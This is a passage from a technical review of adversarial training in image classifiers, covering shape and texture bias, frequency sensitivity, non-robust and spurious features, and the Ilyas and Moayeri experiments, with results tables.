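| Network | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, restyled | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
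| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 8 | 69.8% | 21.6% | 58.2% | 20.4% |

On Caltech-256, the undertrained network and the ℓ2 network have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the ℓ2 network still recognised more than twice as many images after restyling. Lower accuracy therefore cannot explain the robust networks' advantage. Training with the smallest ℓ∞ budget produced most of the gain and lowered clean accuracy by only three or four points. The robust networks still misclassified about four in five restyled images whose originals they had recognised.

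Zhang and Zhu also cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys outlines but leaves local texture mostly intact. In most of these experiments, the robust networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the threat model. Zhang and Zhu examined a network trained against an attacker who shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. Its saliency maps were close to those of a standard network, while the other robust networks' maps followed the objects' contours.

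### Three ImageNet networks

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with robust versions trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3. Each cell below gives the standard network's result first and the robust network's second. The accuracy rows include only images whose originals both versions classified correctly.

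| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 0.26 → 0.65 | 0.25 → 0.66 | 0.22 → 0.70 |
| Accuracy, shuffled patches | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy, restyled | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy, pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy, silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

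The robust networks had a higher shape bias both because they were better at recognising shapes in the cue-conflict images and because they were worse at recognising textures. Each network made between 669 and 877 shape or texture decisions on the 1,200 images. A standard network therefore chose the shape at most about 230 times and the texture at least about 490 times, while a robust network chose the shape at least about 440 times and the texture at most about 300 times.

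Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of image without normal texture, but in their figures the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on restyled images and gained only one point on black-and-white ones. All the robust networks failed on at least three quarters of the silhouettes, which show only an object's outline, although they had recognised the same objects in the original photographs.

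*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the result to ℓ∞ training and to transformers. A standard ResNet-50 classified 17.4% of cue-conflict images by shape. ℓ2 training raised this to 44.0%, and ℓ∞ training raised it to 43.1%. For XCiT-S12, a small transformer, ℓ∞ training raised it from 25.6% to 46.8%. People classified 77.6% of the images by shape.

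Training methods other than adversarial training can also reduce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a substantial reduction from training on images with distorted colours, noise and blur.

### Simpler patterns inside the networks

Chen and colleagues also found that robust networks tend to use simpler patterns internally. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, and they measured its roughness by how much neighbouring weights differ. With robust training, average roughness fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20.

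Network Dissection uses human-drawn outlines of about 1,400 concepts to label the channels of a network. Each channel gets the label of the concept whose outlines best match the places where it responds. With this method, the robust GoogLeNet had twice as many colour detectors as the standard one and a third more texture detectors, but a fifth fewer object detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 13 fewer cat channels than the standard one, but 40 more sky channels and 12 more ceiling channels.

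Robust networks rely less on texture even though they have more texture detectors. To find out why, Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict images the network then classified differently. "Texture" channels also affected shape decisions, and in the robust AlexNet they affected shape and texture decisions about equally. A detector for circular patterns, for example, can help a network find the wheels of a car.

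The "sky" label needs the same caution, because a channel with that label may respond to any smooth, pale area, such as a ceiling. But unlike dogs, skies and ceilings are usually background, so the change in AlexNet gives no reason to think that adversarial training makes a network focus on objects.

### The frequency account

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the shift from a bright sky to dark ground. High-frequency waves change every few pixels, like fine fur or film grain. In most photographs the high-frequency part is faint, so an attacker limited to small changes can easily alter it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial training therefore makes models depend more on low frequencies.

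To test this on CIFAR-10, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network made far fewer errors at the higher frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest.

Zhang and Zhu found a similar contrast with Caltech-256 images that each network had classified correctly. When they kept only the low frequencies, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.1% of the images correctly, the standard network 15.8%, and the undertrained one 14.5%. When they kept only the high frequencies, the robust network classified 3.6% correctly and the standard one 16.5%. The 55-point gap between the robust and standard networks on low-frequency images is the largest difference in any of these tests.

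The frequency account also predicts which everyday image problems should trouble robust models. Noise and many kinds of blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Test images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
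| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |

Fog lowered the robust network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the standard network's by only 6.3, each relative to its accuracy on clean images. The contrast results are less clear because the robust network scored lower but lost fewer points from its clean accuracy (10.3, compared with 14.0 for the standard network). Its lower score may simply reflect its lower accuracy on clean images.

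ImageNet models provide better evidence about contrast. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.6% of images with altered contrast. The figure was 32.1% after robust training with ℓ2 and 29.3% with ℓ∞, although accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 12 or 13 points below the standard model's. For XCiT-S12, robust training lowered accuracy on the altered images from 98.9% to 47.6%. This may be because robust models have learned to ignore faint patterns, and lower contrast makes even outlines faint.

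Frequency does not fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog, but it did much worse. In the heaviest fog its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network without this training. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to also vary with the dataset, training method and architecture, so the details of the CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images.

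### Whether shape bias predicts wider generalisation

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reported that training a ResNet-50 on restyled images made it rely on shape and cope better with many distortions. This suggested that models with more shape bias would generally do better on unfamiliar images. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* using 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because shape bias and robustness both vary between architectures.

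The table shows a selection. "Corrupted" refers to ImageNet-C, and "renditions" to cartoons, paintings, toys and similar versions of ImageNet objects.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 0.48 | 70.4% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 0.69 | 56.1% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
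| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% |
| Two augmentation methods combined (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% |
| Newer standard recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% |

Shape bias predicts little about accuracy in this table. The ℓ2 model with a budget of 1 and the model with combined augmentation have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracy on corrupted images differs by more than 20 points. The newer standard recipe has the lowest shape bias in the table and beats every robust model on all three accuracy measures.

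Among the robust models, accuracy on renditions and similar tests rose with shape bias until shape bias reached about 0.5, then fell. Among the other models, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on these tests and not at all with accuracy on the rest. Across all 48 models, the only consistent pattern was that models with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their robust models are very similar because they differ only in the attack used for training. A larger attack budget both raises shape bias and lowers clean accuracy, so the trends among robust models may be due to the budget rather than shape bias.

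*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) tested a wider range of networks than earlier work, including transformers and vision-language models, and also found that a higher shape bias does not necessarily go with better accuracy on corrupted images.

### When texture is spurious

Fur is part of a cat, and a honeycomb or a strawberry is easier to recognise by its surface than by its outline, so these textures are core features. An image of a cat with elephant skin has no obviously correct label, and the benchmark scores "cat" as correct because people favour shape. Texture is spurious only when it belongs to something other than the labelled object, such as the grass around a cow.

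A model that becomes less sensitive to texture can therefore lose useful evidence. ImageNet has about 150 four-legged species, many with similar outlines, so coat patterns should help tell them apart. ImageNet accuracy falls steadily as shape bias rises, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Gavrikov and Keuper also looked at ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models usually get wrong, often because of spurious cues. Only models with a strong texture bias did markedly better on it. The best of these scored 16.7%, while the robust models scored about 2%.

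Patterns too fine for people to see are more plausibly spurious. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet images, which left them looking almost blank to a person, and networks trained on these images still reached 50% accuracy. Some of what the networks detected may come from the camera or image compression, but some may come from real fur and feathers. Adversarial training suppresses faint patterns from either source.

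### Shape bias and backgrounds

A network can recognise a background by its broad colour, such as the green of a lawn, even without fine texture. The low-frequency images in Zhang and Zhu's experiment keep both the blurred outline of the animal and the green around it, so the robust network's 71.1% could come from either.

Shape bias does not reliably predict background use, as a comparison of the two attack norms shows. The ResNet-50s with the largest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets have similar shape biases, 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. Gavrikov and Keuper saw no notable difference between the norms in how shape bias related to accuracy. On ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, however, only the ℓ2 models from the same public collection had consistently wider gaps than standard models.

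*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) examined scenes more directly. It compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one and networks whose training imitated the development of human vision, using images that varied in abstract shape and scene. The networks with human-like training grouped the images mainly by shape, while the standard and adversarially trained networks grouped them mainly by scene. This evidence is limited because the experiment included only one adversarially trained network and measured how networks represent images, not which cue determines their answers.

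## What the results say about the non-robust-feature account

The texture tests fit part of the non-robust-feature account, because robust networks give up patterns that small changes can reverse. The account supports the hope that these networks rely less on backgrounds only if small changes can reverse most spurious patterns. Ilyas and colleagues never tested that, and Moayeri and colleagues later planted a spurious colour cue that small changes cannot reverse.

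### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues could not delete features from photographs directly. They instead rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set using a robust network, which they had trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Let *g*(*x*) be the values in the network's last hidden layer when it processes image *x*. For each training image *x*, they picked another training image at random and altered it step by step until its values in that layer nearly matched those of *x*:

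$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The rebuilt image *x<sub>r</sub>* has the same label as *x*. Features that the robust network uses still predict this label. All other features come from the randomly chosen starting image, so they should not predict it.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they also rebuilt the training set from a standard network's features.

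| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean test images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it resisted some attacks that defeated the standard network completely. The control network did not resist them, so the rebuilding process alone cannot explain the gain. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encoded one network's weights.

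The gain is still far smaller than that from adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found an even wider gap. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt images correctly classified 2.0% of attacked images, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Further tests suggested that the first network still relied on non-robust features. A robust pattern can consist of many fragile ones, so a new network can learn to detect it in a fragile way. The rebuilt images therefore contain fewer usable non-robust features than the originals, but still contain some.

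### Attacked images with the attacker's label

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only ones that pointed to the right answer. They built the training set in three steps:

1. Choose a target class for each image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
2. Attack the image, within a small ℓ2 budget, so that a standard network assigns it to the target class.
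3. Replace the correct label with the target class.

To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "ship". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. If the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
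|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more striking because the visible object in those images is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from the object would do worse than guessing on the test set.

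The scores on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it includes are dogs. If all 203 have the same number of test images, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

A further control used a robust network to make the attacked CIFAR-10 images. A new network trained on them reached 25.2% test accuracy when the targets were random and 5.8% when the target was the next class. The next-class network scored 65.5% when the researchers also shifted the test labels by one class, so it had learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels. A network trained on next-class images made by attacking the standard network scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels.

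Attacks on a standard network may also add a little robust evidence for the target class. This leakage could explain some of the accuracy with random targets, but not the next-class result, where the robust features mostly favor the wrong class.

Later work has reproduced the main finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the next class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the same procedure to five collections of small medical images and also found useful non-robust features.

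### What the two experiments establish

The relabelling experiment shows that some patterns predict the label on new images even though a small attack can reverse them, and that a standard network will learn these patterns when they indicate a different class from the visible object. The rebuilding experiment shows that changing the training data alone can make a network less vulnerable to attack. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

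Neither experiment separates core features from spurious ones. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so any link between a class and its usual background holds in both. Fragile patterns from the background would help on the test set just as fragile patterns from the object would. Telling them apart would require testing the networks trained on relabelled images on images where the usual background is missing.

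*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimated how many adversarial examples exploit non-robust features by attacking one ResNet-50 and testing the attacked images on four copies trained from different random starting weights. An attack should affect the copies too if it changes a real pattern in the data, but should hardly affect them if it exploits a flaw specific to the first model's weights.

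At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 had little effect on the copies (less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes), compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. When attacks were designed not to affect other networks, a network trained on the resulting images with random targets scored 11.3%, close to guessing. So at the budgets researchers normally use, attacks on a standard network nearly always exploit features that other networks share.

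The same paper measured how large a change was needed to alter the features a network uses. The average was 0.013 under ℓ∞ for a standard network and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training thus moved the network toward features that are about four times as hard to change, as the account predicts.

### A planted colour that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues tested the supposed link between spurious features and vulnerability by adding a spurious cue to CIFAR-10 and checking whether it made networks easier to attack.

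They split the ten classes into two groups of five. They made most images in one group redder by adding 0.25 to every value in the red channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made most images in the other group greener in the same way. The rest got the opposite colour. In the strongest version, 19 out of 20 images had the usual colour for their group. In the weakest, half did, so colour gave no information about the class.

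ResNet-18s were trained without attacks on images with a colour cue, then attacked on test images where the cue had the same correlation with the label. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate on clean images, as expected, because the cue helped. Their advantage was larger under attack, up to four times its size on clean images.

This probably happened because the attack damaged the evidence about the object more than the colour. The choice of halves may also have contributed. Splitting the CIFAR-10 classes in their usual order separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so the network could use colour to distinguish the kinds of object that an attacker can most easily make it confuse.

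Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect with lighting, which they varied by multiplying all pixel values by 1.25 or 0.75. They found a similar result in their ImageNet-9 test, where backgrounds that matched the label usually helped more under attack than on clean images. That test used a more realistic cue, and most of the networks in it had already been adversarially trained.

In all three tests, the cue still predicted the label at test time. The results show that a spurious feature can raise accuracy under attack as long as the correlation holds. A network that depends on the colour would presumably do worse if the colours were swapped.

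The benefit in the colour test is also probably a slower collapse in accuracy as attacks get stronger, rather than lasting resistance. The standard network of Ilyas and colleagues kept only 4.5% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and the colour experiment did not remove the fragile features that such attacks exploit.

### The size of the colour shift

A simple calculation shows why an attacker would struggle to remove this cue. To make a reddened image neutral between the two halves, the attacker has to lower every red value by 0.125 and raise every green value by 0.125. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, which gives these sizes if no value reaches the limits of the scale:

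| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Planted shift of 0.25 in one channel | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| Change that makes the colour neutral | 0.125 | 5.7 |
| Common CIFAR-10 budget | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The neutralising change is four times the common ℓ∞ budget and eleven times the common ℓ2 budget. Its ℓ2 size is even larger than 5, the highest ℓ2 budget used to train the team's robust ImageNet models, which classify much bigger images.

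The planted colour is also a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though it is spurious. If the feature is the average difference between red and green, and the natural colours of the classes are ignored, the strongest version of the cue gives an average signal toward the correct half of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce this signal by 0.063, which leaves 72% of it.

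The lighting cue is similar for pixels of medium brightness. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.625 or 0.375, so the attacker again needs a change of 0.125 to reach the midpoint. Dark pixels hardly change, so the cue is weaker in dark pictures.

### The conflict, premise by premise

Moayeri and colleagues presented their result as evidence against the claim that spurious features lead to adversarial vulnerability. The result refutes some premises of the expected link more than others.

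The colour experiment does not affect the first premise, that models are open to attack because they use non-robust features. Refuting it would require a network that uses only robust features and is still easy to attack within the same budget. The ResNet-18s in the experiment presumably used many non-robust features as well as the colour, and the attacks could exploit those features.

The second premise was that spurious features are largely non-robust. The experiment shows that not all of them are, but it doesn't show how many natural ones are robust, because the researchers chose the size of the shift. A shift of 0.01 would probably have given a different result, since adversarial training removed the faint patterns that Tao and colleagues planted but not the high-contrast digits in MNIST-CIFAR. The wider gaps of ℓ2-trained models on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are more relevant to real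 backgrounds than the planted colour is.

*CausalAdv* proposes a causal theory with a different claim, that the patterns attackers exploit are spurious. A spurious pattern that attackers cannot exploit does not contradict this claim, but an attack that reverses a fragile core feature, such as fine plumage, would contradict it.

Moayeri and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the earlier claims as incomplete rather than wrong, and allow that earlier authors may have meant a different kind of spurious feature. They therefore disagree little with Ilyas and colleagues.

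### Learning from plausible counterfactuals

The relabelling experiment has since been repeated on data with a known spurious cue. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, from May 2025, used Waterbirds and compared ordinary attacks with "plausible counterfactuals". These are images changed as little as possible to get a different answer from a network, while still looking like members of the new class. For an image *x* and a target label *ỹ*, the method looks for

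$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\|x'-x\|_0$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second pushes the network's prediction towards the target label. The third uses an estimate, *q̂*, of how typical the image is of the target class. The last counts the changed values, so it favours changing only a few pixels. The constants γ, τ and β set the balance between the terms.

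As in the original experiment, each altered image got the target label. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels:

| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| ℓ2 attack, target labels | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| ℓ∞ attack, target labels | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without the last two terms | 88.6% | 63.0% |
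| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The paper gives the gain over standard training as 12%, though its table shows 11.1 points. Either figure is large compared with the variation between runs, which was about 1.5 points for both methods. Saliency maps were consistent with the accuracies. Networks trained on the other kinds of altered image still focused heavily on the background, while training on plausible counterfactuals shifted the focus to the bird.

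Relabelling breaks the link between background and label, but that alone does not explain the gain. The networks trained on ordinary attacks also had relabelled images, and their worst-group accuracy was lower than that of standard training. The gain must come from what the counterfactuals change in the picture. It is unclear which of the plausibility and sparsity terms matters, because every version in the table has both or neither. The paper is also unclear about the relabelling, since it describes the targets both as incorrect labels and as labels chosen uniformly at random. With two classes, an incorrect label is always the opposite one, so most water backgrounds would go with "landbird", while a random label would make the background uninformative.

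The results for ordinary attacks are more informative about the non-robust-feature account. Those networks learned to classify birds from small perturbations, and they still failed most often when the background was unusual. This suggests that the perturbations contained evidence about backgrounds as well as birds, and so that some of the background evidence a standard network uses is non-robust. That partly supports the second premise, but it doesn't show how much of the background evidence is robust and would survive adversarial training.

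The plausible-counterfactual method alters each image only once, to fool a fixed network, and changes the label, so the improvement it produced is not evidence for adversarial training. The gain was also specific to Waterbirds. On SpuCoAnimals, where large dogs are mostly outdoors and small ones indoors, the paper reports an advantage over ordinary attacks but not over standard training.

### Other explanations since 2024

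Several recent papers examine why networks use non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) supports the first premise with a proof. For a two-layer network on data with one robust and one non-robust feature, standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training suppresses it and strengthens the robust one. The proof assumes that both kinds of feature exist, which the relabelling experiment showed for photographs.

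Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, which means that the network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the feature the attacker is targeting.

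In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The evidence from ImageNet is less direct. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18s trained with different ℓ2 budgets and fitted sparse autoencoders to them. These are networks trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust ResNets, which is what less superposition would produce.

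The relabelling experiment also fits this theory. If an attack works by activating useful features that overlap with the target, training on attacked images teaches the new network those features. Gorton and Lewis do not rule out other causes, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two theories. It proposes that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features because those features change most under attack and also interfere most with other features. Neither theory gives a reason to expect the fragile features to belong to the background.

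### Which versions survive

The strong version of the account treats non-robust and spurious features as the same thing. The survey by Moraffah and colleagues explicitly equates them in the phrase "non-robust features, a.k.a. spurious features". The planted colour refutes this version because it is spurious but robust. The original experiments do not support the reverse claim, that every non-robust feature is spurious, and fine plumage is a counterexample.

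The habit persists in newer work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 1 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They call the 5,002 images that only the standard network classified correctly the "Spurious Set". But the standard network may have recognized some of those images from features of the object itself, such as a bird's feathers, rather than from its surroundings.

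The paper's main finding concerns the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly. It argues that non-robust features misled the standard network on these images. With their fine detail removed, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Transferring that detail to other images almost never caused the same error, so its effect depended on how it fitted with the rest of the image.

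Some of the 2,140 images are probably borderline cases, since any two networks will classify some images differently. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of them from the set, but a similar number of new images took their place, as expected near a decision boundary. Still, if non-robust features sometimes cause a network to misclassify clean images, they are not always the helpful shortcuts described in the usual account.

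The results fit a more limited version of the account well. At common perturbation budgets, attacks on standard networks mostly exploit predictive patterns that other networks also learn, and adversarial training makes a network rely on patterns that are harder to change. Superposition may explain why the patterns that attacks exploit are fragile, but they would still be predictive.

The evidence also supports the modest claim that some spurious features reach the network as fragile patterns, and that adversarial training can suppress these. The faint patterns that Tao and colleagues planted are the clearest example. Predicting whether adversarial training would suppress the use of a lake or a lawn as a cue requires first measuring how far an attacker can move the features the network uses to detect it.
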